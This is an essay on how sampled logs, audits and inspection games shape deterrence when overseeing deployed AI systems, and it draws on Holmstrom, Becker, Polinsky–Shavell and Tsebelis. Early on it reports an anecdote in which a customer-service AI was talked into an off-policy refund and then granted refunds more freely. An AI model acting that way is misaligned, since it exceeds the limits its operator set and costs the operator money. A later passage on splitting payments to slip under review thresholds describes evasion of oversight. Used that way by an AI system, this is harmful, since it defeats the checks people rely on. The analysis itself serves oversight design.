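# Audit sampling and hidden risk-taking in deployed AI systems

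## How checking a sample works and why it leaves room for hidden risk

Audit sampling means checking some records, periods or sites and drawing conclusions about all of them. Auditors of company accounts rely on it because reading every invoice of a large firm usually costs more than it is worth. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same trade-off. A company that lets an AI system answer customers, move money or write software soon holds more logs than its staff can read, so someone reads a sample and infers the rest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of every automated workflow as impractical at scale.

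That inference is not purely statistical, because the records come from companies and employees who know that most of their work will go unread and who may gain by cutting corners in the unread part.

### A refund system, its principal and its agent

Amla (2026), an executive at the IT-services firm Kyndryl, describes a customer-service system that ran on a language model and could pay out refunds. A customer persuaded it to grant a refund that company policy did not allow, then left a glowing public review. The system, which nobody had hacked, began to grant refunds more freely. Digital Today reports a similar account from an IBM executive, and a remark by a manager at the software firm Agiloft that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale as small errors accumulate. These are vendors' anecdotes, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

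In economics, the principal is the party that wants something done safely, and the agent is the party that does it and knows more about how it is done. (The agent in this sense is usually a person or a firm, not an "AI agent", the software industry's term for a program that acts on its own over several steps.) Moral hazard occurs when the agent takes more risk than the principal wants because the principal cannot see what the agent does and others bear part of the harm.

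In the refund case, the retailer is a better candidate for the agent than the software is, because it has a career and a reputation to lose. United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* points out that an algorithm has neither. Suppose the retailer has promised the model's developer that an employee will approve every refund above $500. Approvals cost wages and slow the queue, so a manager drops the step. Refunds now go out faster, customers are pleased, and the developer sees no change. Dropping the step is a risk rather than a plain theft because most weeks nothing bad happens.

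Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the fact that the principal cannot observe the action and therefore cannot write it into a contract. One of his examples is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could watch him work, the best contract would pay a flat wage and require one unit of effort. If she sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract ties his pay to the running time but, with the numbers Holmstrom chose, gets only half a unit of effort, so the machine lasts half as long on average. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) cautions against taking "effort" literally, since the model fits many kinds of hidden action. For an AI company, the action could be how thoroughly it tests before a release, or how many people it assigns to read the alerts at night.

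How far AI payments meet the other half of the definition, that others bear part of the harm, depends on the law. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a consumer who gave an AI agent her credentials is presumed to have authorised the transfers it makes, even those that go beyond what she intended. Credit card users have more room to dispute a purchase, and the merchant usually takes the loss. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they could be liable for the mistakes of AI tools with access to their accounts, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports, though such warnings do not override federal consumer protection. Courts have not settled whether a user has a claim against the company that built the payment tool. Until they do, that company can save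 money on safeguards and leave much of the resulting loss with its users or with merchants.

### Who checks whom

The retailer is an agent of the developer and a principal to its own staff. Most organisations that handle AI hold several such positions at once, and what they can see from each one differs a good deal.

A regulator wants the developer to test its models and report what goes wrong, but the developer holds the test results. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps who knows what after an AI product reaches the market. Cloud hosts and model developers can tell which businesses build on a model. Application providers hold records of how people use their applications. People who are harmed know about the harm first-hand but often do not know that AI was involved. In June 2024, governments mostly lacked the power to demand usage data, and companies reported incidents only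 through voluntary programmes.

The developer and the operator (the company that runs the system or supervises it in use) have different information about what happens around the model. The developer may see the requests that reach its servers, but it does not see whether an employee at the retailer reviewed a refund before approving it.

The operator has the same problem with its own employees. Someone whose job is to approve the system's actions can click "approve" all day without reading, and on most days the outcome will be the same as if they had read everything. IMDA therefore advises companies to audit the approvers as well as the software. Companies can track how often a person rejects or changes what the system proposes, and how long each decision takes. A very low rejection rate may point to rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the system rarely errs, so a manager would need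 to investigate further to tell which.

A buyer of a model or a finished AI product depends on the seller to explain how it was built and where it failed in testing. IMDA calls this problem "third-party opacity" and suggests that buyers demand disclosures and logs of what the product does. If the seller offers neither, IMDA suggests that buyers restrict the product's use, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

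With so many pairs, each party can assume that another is checking. When a decision then causes harm, according to United Nations University, the developer blames the institution that chose how to use the model, the institution blames the vendor, and the vendor blames the training data.

### Logs, audits and inspections

Partial checks come in different forms, and each leaves different things out.

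| Form of check | What the checker looks at | When | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled logs | Records of single actions: a conversation, a refund, a call to another program | Continually, or in batches soon after the event | The operator's staff, the developer, or software that passes cases to people |
| Audit | Documents, procedures, test results and a selection of records, compared with a written standard | At intervals, often yearly, or before a product goes on sale | An internal audit team or an outside firm |
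| Inspection | A site or a running system as it is on the day | On a visit, announced or not | A public authority or someone acting for it |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards set in advance. Internal teams know the system better and can fix faults early, but outsiders trust their findings less, partly because companies rarely publish them. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act assigns external audits to "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to examine a system's documentation and the procedures behind it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for inspections by authorised officials.

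A log reviewer sees only what the system recorded. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling from the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, warns that nobody can find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents and look for the matching entries in the books. Similarly, a reviewer of the refund system can start from the bank statement and look for a log entry and an approval behind each payment. When documents are missing and some items can't be examined, an auditor following the standard asks whether the conclusion would change if all of those items were wrong. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence.

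An audit covers more than a log review, including how a company trains its staff or decides on a release, but it relies on documents the company prepared, often knowing the audit date in advance. An inspector sees the company's actual operations, but only for a day.

### When the threat of a check is enough

The overseer hopes that the possibility of a check will change behaviour even in cases where nobody opens the record. Whether it does depends on a simple calculation.

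Call the share of records or cases that somebody checks the review rate, p. Looking at a violation does not guarantee seeing it, so let the recognition rate, q, be the chance that a checker who looks at a violation sees that it is one. The PCAOB standard has a close relative of this idea in "nonsampling risk", which includes the possibility that an auditor examines a document and fails to notice the misstatement in it. That risk would remain even if the auditor examined everything. The detection probability is the product of the two rates, p × q. If a violation is worth g to the party that commits it, and detection brings a penalty F, then the threat deters the violation when

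p × q × F ≥ g

that is, when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain.

Suppose the retailer can save $100,000 by sending a batch of refunds through without the promised approvals. The developer reviews 2% of batches, and its reviewers notice a missing approval half the time. The detection probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the penalty has to reach $10 million before the shortcut stops being profitable. Raising the review rate to 10% lowers the required penalty to $2 million. Keeping the rate at 2% but training reviewers to recognise every missing approval lowers it only to $5 million.

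These penalties are large relative to the $100,000 saved, and it isn't clear that anyone would impose them or could collect them. Holmstrom noted that an agent's wealth limits how much a contract can take from him. A retailer with $1 million in assets cannot pay $10 million, so F is at most $1 million for that firm. At 50% recognition, the developer would then have to review 20% of batches.

The sums awarded can be very small. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and ordered it to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars. The award compensated one customer for a false statement, and the tribunal did not find that the airline had taken a hidden risk. But if such awards were the only cost of running a chatbot carelessly, and one misled customer in a hundred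 pursued a claim, the expected cost per misled customer would be about eight dollars.

The condition depends on the violator's gain, not on the harm to others. Deterring a shortcut that saves $100,000 takes the same penalty whether it endangers $50,000 or $50 million of other people's money. The condition also assumes a party that knows the odds, weighs them calmly, and is indifferent between a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $100,000. Real managers may fear the large loss more than that, or may not believe it will happen. The inspection game, a model from game theory, deals with how an overseer should choose p when the other side is also choosing its strategy.

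If the overseer skipped the checking and only punished disasters, the penalties would have to be very large. If dropping the approvals leads to a serious loss one time in a thousand, a penalty that falls only after a loss must exceed $100 million to outweigh a $100,000 saving. A check on conduct can catch the shortcut in the other 999 cases too. This agrees with Holmstrom's general result that, in his model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off than a contract based on outcomes alone. He also found that monitors that catch any shirking with some positive probability are nearly as good as watching the agent directly, but he thought them of limited interest because real monitoring is seldom so reliable.

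### What a random sample finds and misses

Deterrence needs a believable chance of detection, and for that the overseer has to know what a sample of a given size can catch. Suppose a fault occurs in a share r of all records and a reviewer draws n records at random. Each record is clean with probability 1 − r, so all n are clean with probability (1 − r)^n, and the chance that the sample includes at least one fault is

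1 − (1 − r)^n

To make this chance 95%, n has to be roughly 3 divided by r. If one record in 100 has a fault, the sample needs about 300 records, and if one in 10,000 does, it needs about 30,000. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large, because missing a fault in the sample has the same effect as not sampling it.

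The total number of records hardly affects the chance that a random sample catches a fault. A sample of 30,000 records is about as likely to include a one-in-10,000 fault when it is drawn from a billion records as when it is drawn from 10 million. More frequent faults can be found with smaller samples.

Suppose a reviewer reads a 1% random sample of a retailer's 10 million records a year, or 100,000 records. If one record in 100 contains a wrong answer about delivery times, she will find around 1,000 of them and can estimate the true rate at 1%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. If one in 10,000 contains an improper refund, she will find around ten, enough to know that the problem exists and roughly how common it is. But if the system sends a supplier's payment to a fraudster's account only once that year, that record has a 1% chance of being in her sample. If she has a 50% chance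 of recognizing the problem when she reads the record, her chance of catching it is 0.5%.

Suppose the thousand improper refunds in the pile cost $50 each and the one misdirected payment cost $5 million. The reviewer will most likely scale up from her sample to a yearly loss of about $50,000, when the true loss is $5.05 million.

Her method is correct. In the PCAOB standard's example of the same procedure, an auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. This works because the errors are spread over many items. If the entire $60,000 had been in one item, the auditor would have had a one in twenty chance of drawing it and projecting $1.2 million, and would otherwise have projected zero. The projections would still average $60,000 over many audits, but any single audit would be far off.

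It is also easy to read too much into a clean sample. Audit samples often contain no errors, and the National Academies text on the statistics of auditing shows that the usual formulas then give an estimated uncertainty of zero, as though the auditor had proved that nothing was wrong. The formula above gives a more realistic result. If 300 of the 10 million records were bad, a 1% sample would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. So after checking 100,000 records and finding no errors, the reviewer can say, at the customary 95% confidence, that fewer than about 300 bad records exist. That is a fine result if each one is an awkward reply to a customer, but she would want to know much more if each could be a misdirected payment.

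Discovery sampling addresses cases where a single defective item matters. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, auditors who use it expect the inventory to comply, and one failed item often triggers action. They still need to check a great many items if the defect is rare.

Sampling is much better at exposing repeated risk-taking than a single gamble. If each skipped approval has a 0.5% chance of being detected, an operator who skips the approval once will almost certainly escape, while one who skips it 600 times faces about a 95% chance that a reviewer catches at least one instance. The 95% figure assumes that the 600 chances of detection are independent. That assumption fails if the reviewers do not know what a missing approval looks like, because they will then miss it every time.

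### Choosing records by risk

The obvious remedy is to check riskier records more closely. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they judge any sampling risk unacceptable, such as those large enough to distort the accounts by themselves, and sample the rest. IMDA likewise advises companies to prioritize monitoring high-risk actions, such as financial transactions and database changes.

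The gain can be large. Suppose 50,000 of the retailer's 10 million records are payments above $500. The reviewer still reads 100,000 records, but she now reads all 50,000 large payments and draws the other 50,000 at random from the remaining records. The review rate for large payments rises from 1% to 100%, so she is certain to see the misdirected $5 million. If she has a 50% chance of recognizing a violation when she reads it, the penalty needed to deter a $100,000 violation among the large payments falls from $20 million to $200,000.

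This leaves fewer reviews for the rest of the pile, where the review rate drops to about 0.5% and the penalty needed doubles to roughly $40 million. An operator who learns of the $500 line can split one payment of $5,000 into eleven smaller ones. Splitting leaves more records to find, but at these rates the chance that a reviewer catches any of the eleven is below 3%, against 50% for the single large payment. The line also reflects someone's judgment about which records are risky. A conversation in which the system gives a stranger another customer's address involves no payment, so it falls in the part that reviewers rarely check.

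Choosing what to check based on past findings can also be self-reinforcing. United Nations University gives the example of a fraud-detection system that concentrates on particular communities because investigators looked there more often before. The extra checks produce more findings, which then seem to justify the choice. For a company that oversees AI systems, the equivalent is to keep reading refund logs because the last scandal was about refunds.

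Selecting part of the sample at random guards against some of this. The PCAOB standard requires that every item in a sampled population have a chance of being selected, and a reviewer who reads only flagged records cannot tell how common faults are among the rest. Reviewing the 50,000 random records in the example catches few rare acts, but it can reveal a common kind of fault that nobody thought to flag.

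Software can now read every record, and United Nations University expects it to move oversight from periodic inspection towards continuous verification. In practice, a program that reads everything and passes a few cases to people is another way of choosing cases by risk. Deterrence still depends on the chance that a bad record reaches a person who recognises it. Suppose the program flags 30% of the improper batches and the human reviewer recognises half of those. Detection is then 15%, and a penalty of about $670,000 deters the $100,000 shortcut, even if people read only one record in a hundred overall. But the 30% is an average over the kinds of violation that somebody tested. For a kind that the program never flags, the rate is zero, so no penalty would deter it.

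## Theory of how often to check and how hard to punish

If the condition p × q × F ≥ g is right, a 1% detection probability with a $10 million penalty deters a $100,000 shortcut just as well as a 50% probability with a $200,000 penalty. Reviewers cost money every day, while a penalty costs the overseer almost nothing until it is imposed. This suggests that rare checks with very large penalties are the cheapest policy, and much of the theory of enforcement concerns why they may not be.

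### Rare checks and large penalties

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) makes the economic case for combining rare checks with heavy punishments. Suppose offenders respond only to the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction times the size of the punishment. If the police halve the probability and the courts double the fine, offences and harm stay the same, but spending on police falls. Repeating the step saves more. For such offenders, the cheapest policy is to push the probability arbitrarily close to zero and raise the punishment to match. Fines suit this policy best because they only transfer money, whereas the public has to pay for prisons.

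Suppose the retailer in the refund example sends 1,000 batches a year and each review costs $5,000. At 50% recognition, reviewing 10% of batches costs the developer $500,000 a year and requires a $2 million penalty. Reviewing only one batch a year reduces the review cost to $5,000 but raises the required penalty to $200 million.

Becker did not expect real offenders to behave this way. He noted that people with judicial experience generally think a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, and statistical studies of seven US felonies mostly agreed. In his model, this pattern means offenders like risk, since they would rather face a small chance of a heavy punishment than a larger chance of a light one. Checking less often and raising fines would then produce more offences, so the best policy combines moderately frequent checks with moderate fines. He also suggested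 that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the work that followed. Its starting aim is to deter people whose violations do more harm than they gain, rather than to stop every violation. If an act does harm h and the detection probability is d, a fine of h/d achieves this by making the expected fine equal to the harm. With $300,000 of harm and a 5% detection probability, the fine is $6 million. The overseer can set it without knowing what the shortcut is worth to the retailer, which is often harder to find out than the harm.

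When the overseer can choose both the fine and the detection probability, Polinsky and Shavell agree with Becker that the fine should take everything the violator owns, provided the parties are indifferent to risk. They add that the overseer should tolerate some violations that do more harm than good. If the expected fine equals the harm, lowering the review rate slightly allows only those additional violations where the violator gains nearly as much as others are harmed. Society therefore loses very little and spends less on reviewers.

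The two works disagree about how risk aversion changes the answer. Becker thought it strengthened the case for rare checks, because large fines deter cautious people more easily. Polinsky and Shavell count the burden of living with a small chance of ruin as a loss to society, since nobody else gains from it, and conclude that smaller fines and more frequent checks are generally better. That burden would disappear if penalties fell only on parties who broke a clear rule, everyone obeyed, and checkers never made mistakes, but checkers do make mistakes.

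Errors in both directions weaken deterrence. The recognition rate q already accounts for missed violations. Let e be the chance that a checker wrongly accuses a party that complied. Compliance then carries an expected penalty of its own, and the deterrence condition becomes

p × (q − e) × F ≥ g

If the retailer's reviewers also wrongly accuse one in ten of the compliant batches they check, the penalty needed at a 10% review rate rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. People who follow the rules then risk that penalty too, which is another reason to keep it moderate.

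Another difficulty is that one reviewer usually looks for many kinds of violation at once. If the developer raises the penalty for misleading replies so that it can read fewer logs, it also becomes less likely to find misdirected payments, for which the penalty may already be as high as the retailer can pay. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when a single review rate covers many kinds of violation, penalties should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. Rising penalties also give a manager who has skipped approvals a reason not to falsify the log as well. If skipping approvals already costs the firm everything it owns, the manager loses nothing more by falsifying the log.

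Polinsky and Shavell collected figures showing that actual penalties were far below Becker's extreme. The US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually added a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, so each dollar of underpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. Monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm they had caused, excluding restitution and private lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that in many areas the authorities could double fines and check less without reducing deterrence. This assumes that the authorities can keep the new rate of checking at the level they choose.

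### The inspection game

Overseers change their review rates over time. A developer that reads a thousand batches without finding anything will question whether the reviewers are worth paying, and a retailer may anticipate that. In the inspection game, which describes this situation, an inspector chooses whether to check and an inspected party chooses whether to comply, each without knowing the other's choice.

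Suppose the shortcut now saves the retailer g = $20,000 per batch, and getting caught costs it a penalty of F = $200,000, which goes to the state. A check costs the developer c = $5,000. A violation that nobody checks costs the developer L = $100,000, while a check always finds the violation in time to prevent that loss. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Developer checks | Developer does not check |
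|---|---|---|
| Retailer complies | Retailer 0, developer −5 | Retailer 0, developer 0 |
| Retailer takes the shortcut | Retailer −180, developer −5 | Retailer 20, developer −100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always checked, the retailer would comply, and the developer would stop checking to save $5,000. The retailer would then take the shortcut, and the developer would start checking again. In the only stable outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

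Let p be the chance of a check. The shortcut brings the retailer g − pF on average and compliance brings zero, so the retailer is indifferent when

p = g/F = 20/200 = 10%

Let v be the chance of a violation. A check costs the developer c, and not checking costs it vL on average, so the developer is indifferent when

v = c/L = 5/100 = 5%

If p were above 10%, the retailer would never take the shortcut and the developer would have no reason to check. If v were above 5%, the developer would check every batch and the retailer would stop taking the shortcut.

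If the penalty doubles to $400,000, each check becomes a stronger deterrent, and the developer halves its checking rate to 20/400, or 5%. The retailer still takes the shortcut in 5% of batches, because the penalty does not appear in the formula for v.

*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. A follow-up, *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), used two richer models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two courses of action. In both models, as in the first paper, heavier penalties changed how the police behaved but not the crime rate.

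The paradox could easily mislead someone who counts only detected violations. The retailer takes a shortcut in 5% of batches at either penalty. At the lower penalty the developer catches 10% of those shortcuts, or one per 200 batches. At the higher penalty it catches 5% of them, or one per 400 batches, so the number of detected violations halves.

The formulas also imply that cheaper checks and more accurate reviewers would reduce violations. If better software cuts the cost of a check from $5,000 to $2,500, the violation rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If reviewers miss half of the violations in the batches they check, each check prevents only half as much loss, so the violation rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the developer has to check 20% of batches to keep the retailer indifferent.

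L is the overseer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. If customers bear $90,000 of the $100,000, the developer weighs a $5,000 check against a $10,000 loss, and the retailer takes the shortcut half the time. If the developer's share falls below $5,000, it never checks and the retailer always takes the shortcut. Penalizing the overseer for violations it failed to look for can therefore reduce violations more than raising the violator's fine.

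### Where the penalty paradox fails

The paradox holds only when the penalty exceeds the gain. With a $15,000 penalty, the retailer profits even when the developer catches it, so it takes the shortcut every time. Raising the penalty to $200,000 cuts violations from 100% to 5%, but further increases have no effect.

The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a version in which the inspector collects the fine, and a larger fine does reduce violations. In the retailer's case, a developer that kept the $200,000 penalty would gain more from checking, and the violation rate would be c/(L + F), or about 1.7%. Doubling the penalty would lower the rate to 1%. The formula doesn't account for such an inspector's motive to report violations that didn't happen.

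In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from studies done mainly in the United Kingdom and concluded that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. In the revised game, rewarding people who obey the law reduced offending more dependably than harsher punishment did. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects to the use of mixed strategies, arguing in the context of tax evasion that the two sides' payoffs depend on each other and that mixed strategies do not determine how rational players would act.

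One can fairly object that no manager decides at random whether to skip an approval. One reply is to read the 5% as the share of retailers that cheat, each of which may be sure of its choice. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use this reading in a larger model, where people copy whoever seems to be doing better and nobody needs to work out an equilibrium. But gradual adjustment can also make the violation and inspection rates cycle, with lax years followed by crackdowns. A heavier penalty might then reduce violations only until inspectors notice that they are finding fewer and check less often.

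Spengler compares Tsebelis's result with Becker's and attributes the difference to how the probability of detection is set. In Becker's model, it doesn't depend on what the offender does, while in Tsebelis's, the inspector reacts to the offender. A team that must read 500 logs a week whatever it finds is closer to Becker's case, so a heavier penalty should reduce violations there. Tsebelis's paradox is more likely to apply if the team's budget depends on last year's findings.

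### Committing to a review rate

The developer in the game would do much better if it could commit to an inspection strategy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who acts as a "leader" by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains that only the inspector can take this role, because a party with a duty to obey the rules can't openly announce how often it will break them.

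If the developer commits to checking slightly more than 10% of batches, the shortcut loses money on average, so the retailer always complies. The review rate has hardly changed, but the retailer no longer expects the developer to cut back when violations become rare. The mathematician Maschler found this in 1966. Von Stengel proves a general version in which the inspector checks at the same rate as without commitment and is better off, while the inspected party is no worse off.

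The table compares the developer's average cost per batch with and without commitment.

| Penalty | Can the developer commit? | Batches checked | Batches with a shortcut | Cost of checks | Loss from shortcuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | No | 10% | 5% | $500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| $400,000 | No | 5% | 5% | $250 | $4,750 | $5,000 |
| $200,000 | Yes | Just over 10% | None | About $500 | $0 | About $500 |
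| $400,000 | Yes | Just over 5% | None | About $250 | $0 | About $250 |

If the developer cannot commit in advance to how often it will check, doubling the penalty does not reduce its total cost, because its losses from shortcuts rise by exactly as much as its spending on checks falls. If it can commit, doubling the penalty halves the total cost, as Becker's argument implies.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the retailer always complies, each check wastes $5,000 because it finds no violation, and the developer will be tempted to skip it. If the retailer suspects this, the two sides are back in the original game. Von Stengel's inspector therefore leaves the decision to a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. A developer could do something similar by having an outside firm draw the batches and publish how many reviews took place.

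An inspector also cannot commit to further inspections once its budget is spent. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. The inspected party complies while visits remain, then violates in every remaining period in which it had planned to, so the timing of inspections matters as well as their number.

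Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who tell the inspected party their procedures in advance but whose tests sometimes raise false alarms. Under what they call reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies, so every alarm is false. An inspector who understands this has little reason to follow up on an alarm, but alarms don't deter violations if no one follows up on them.

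Some authorities prefer to keep their review rate secret. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that these authorities may hope people will overestimate the rate, since behaviour depends on what people believe it to be. However, an authority that keeps its rate secret loses the benefit of commitment, because nobody can hold it to a rate it never announced. Beliefs can also be slow to change. If people take a year to notice that the detection probability has risen from 10% to 15%, the authority pays for a year of extra checks before they deter anyone.

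### Checking what people report

So far the overseer has checked conduct without first receiving a report from the party it oversees. Often, though, the overseer starts with a report, such as a tax return or an operator's statement that nothing went wrong last month. Economists use the term "costly state verification" for situations where one party knows the true state and the other can learn it only by paying for an audit.

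A loan is the usual example. Suppose an investor lends to a firm whose project earns $200,000 four times in five and $50,000 otherwise, and only the firm sees the result. The firm owes $100,000 after a good result and the whole $50,000 after a bad one. If the investor never audited, the firm would always report a bad result, and when the project earned $200,000 it would keep $150,000 instead of $100,000.

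The investor doesn't need to audit reports of a good result, because no firm gains by falsely reporting one. Auditing every report of a bad result, at $6,000 each, would keep the firm honest at an average cost of $1,200 per loan. Auditing only a random share of the bad reports costs less. Suppose a firm that lies and gets caught forfeits the full $200,000. If the investor audits a share a of the bad reports, lying leaves the firm with (1 − a) × $150,000 on average, and honesty leaves it with $100,000. The two are equal at a = 1/3, so auditing just over a third of bad reports is enough, and the average cost falls to about $400 per loan.

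This saving depends on how much a liar can lose. If the law lets the investor take only the $100,000 owed plus a $10,000 penalty, he has to audit five-sixths of the bad reports. With no penalty beyond the debt, he has to audit all of them, and the random scheme saves nothing. The investor must also be able to commit to auditing, because when the scheme works, every audit confirms an honest report, and he would rather keep the $6,000 than audit.

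Safety reports are more expensive to verify than firms' reports on their loans. A firm that wants to cheat its investor has to report that the project did badly, which is unusual, while an operator that wants to hide a violation reports that all went well, as operators usually do. If operators report that all went well in 95 of 100 monthly reports, the overseer can skip auditing only the other five. Most of the saving then has to come from auditing a random sample of those 95.

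Overseers can get more violators to report themselves by lowering the fine for those who do. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the detection probability is 10%, so a violator who keeps quiet expects to pay $100. If the fine for reporting himself is $99, he reports, and the violation still costs him almost as much. The authority saves the effort of finding him, and someone can contain the damage early, which may be worth much more than the fine when a chemical is leaking or a faulty payment system is still running.

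The discount works only while the overseer keeps looking for those who stay silent. If the detection probability drops to 5%, silence costs $50 on average and nobody will pay $99 to confess. The offer also assumes that the firm knows what its staff are doing, and a developer that doesn't read its logs won't find violations there to report. Polinsky and Shavell credit the legal scholar Arlen with observing that a company may prefer not to monitor its employees if finding and reporting their violations would make the company liable.

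### Rare harm and limited assets

Suppose an operator updates its payment system 100 times a year and skips a safety test each time, and one skipped test in 1,000 causes an accident. Each skipped test saves $20,000, so the operator saves $2 million a year. Its chance of having no accident that year is 0.999^100, or about 90%. So in about nine years out of ten, a manager who skips the tests will look better than one who runs them to anyone who judges only by costs and accidents.

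Suppose that skipping the test causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, and that an accident does $50 million of damage. Each skipped test then does $50,000 of expected harm to save $20,000, so the operator ought to run the test. An operator that could pay for all the damage would run it. But suppose the operator owns only $5 million and is penalised only after an accident. It can lose at most $5 million, so each skipped test costs it $5,000 on average and still saves $20,000. It will skip the test whether the penalty is $50 million or $500 million. The penalty would deter it only if it had more than $20 million in assets.

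Penalizing the omission itself can work where penalizing the accident fails. If checks find 2% of omissions, a $1 million penalty deters them. The operator can pay that, or even the $2.5 million needed at that detection rate to match the expected harm. If the penalty takes all of the operator's $5 million, a detection probability of 0.4% is enough. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point with a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. The owner may be unable to pay $10 million after a rupture but able to pay $1 million for using the tank.

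Limited assets also affect less clear-cut decisions than whether to skip a test. An operator deciding how many hours to spend on testing compares the wages with its own possible loss of $5 million, although others stand to lose $50 million. It will therefore stop testing too early, even if it never breaks a specific rule.

An overseer that penalises the act rather than the resulting harm has to know which acts are dangerous and roughly how dangerous they are. That is easier for chemical tanks than for a new kind of software. If nobody can estimate the expected harm, actual damage may be the only usable basis for a penalty. The firm's assets might also be larger than they look if a parent company has guaranteed its debts. Insurance would pay the victims, but it would also weaken the operator's incentive to avoid accidents unless the insurer checks the safety tests or charges more when they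 are missing.

Limited ability to pay also affects the choice of whom to penalise. If an employee is fined more than they can pay, the employee and employer together bear less than the full penalty, so Polinsky and Shavell would charge the employer for the rest. But the most an employer can do to punish an employee is cut their salary or dismiss them, so Polinsky and Shavell see a possible role for personal criminal liability even when the company can afford the fine.

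### When checks pull effort away from other work

Most jobs involve several tasks, and an overseer can usually check some of them much more easily than others. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a factory scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from exhaust gas. An inspector can easily see whether the factory has installed one but may be unable to tell how well the staff clean it. A rule that penalises only missing scrubbers gets scrubbers installed but gives the factory too little reason to clean them. Similarly, a developer that penalises missing approvals will get approvals, but employees may approve refunds without reading them.

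Economists call this the multitasking problem. In its more troubling form, a stronger incentive on the checked task can reduce effort on the unchecked one. Suppose an employee divides an eight-hour day between clearing the refund queue, which her employer can measure, and investigating odd cases, which it can't. She takes some pride in the investigations, which are worth $10 an hour to her at first and $1 less for each hour she has already spent on them. If the employer pays a bonus of $4 per hour of cleared queue, she investigates for six hours, until continuing is worth no more to her than the bonus. If the bonus doubles to $8, she investigates for only two hours.

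Suppose an hour on the queue is worth $10 to the employer and an hour of investigation is worth $30. The employer gets $200 of work a day under the smaller bonus and $120 under the larger one, before subtracting the bonus. But her output on the queue, which is the measured task, has tripled from two hours to six, so a manager who looked only at the queue would think the larger bonus was a great success.

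The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. An employee with time to spare could clear more of the queue without giving up any investigation. If clearing the queue made odd cases easier to spot, rewarding that work might even improve the investigations. An employer who suspects that the tasks compete can keep the bonus small, or give the investigations to someone whose pay does not depend on the queue.

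A rule about conduct also tends to leave out the amount of activity. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a driver who meets the emissions standard has no reason to consider the pollution from driving more miles. Similarly, a retailer that approves every refund above $500 as promised has met its obligation, whether it sends the system a thousand refunds a day or a million. Making firms pay for all the harm they cause, whatever the reason for it, would give them a reason to limit the volume and to read each request before approving it. But a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm would still ignore most of it.

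## Theory of announced, random and periodic inspections

The employee who neglects odd cases does so partly because she knows that her employer measures only the refund queue. An overseer can often withhold such knowledge by hiding which records it will read or when an inspector will arrive. But when checks are scarce, secrecy can lead to more violations than announcing the checks would.

### Announcing where the checks will be

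Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, considers police who can patrol only some of a city's roads. Suppose there are ten roads, each officer covers one, speeding on a road is worth $30 to a driver, and the fine is $100. The deterrence condition implies that drivers who don't know where the police are will obey only if the chance of a check is at least 30%. With two officers the chance is 20%, so everyone speeds on all ten roads. If the police announce which two roads they patrol, drivers obey on those two and speed on the other eight. With four officers the chance is 40%, so drivers obey on all ten roads if the patrol locations are secret, but would speed on six if the police announced them.

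Police with two officers can do better still by announcing a pool of six roads and hiding which two they patrol. The chance of a check on any road in the pool is one in three, which is enough to deter speeding there, so drivers speed on only the four roads outside the pool. Lazear gives a real example from California, where the Highway Patrol announced on television before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

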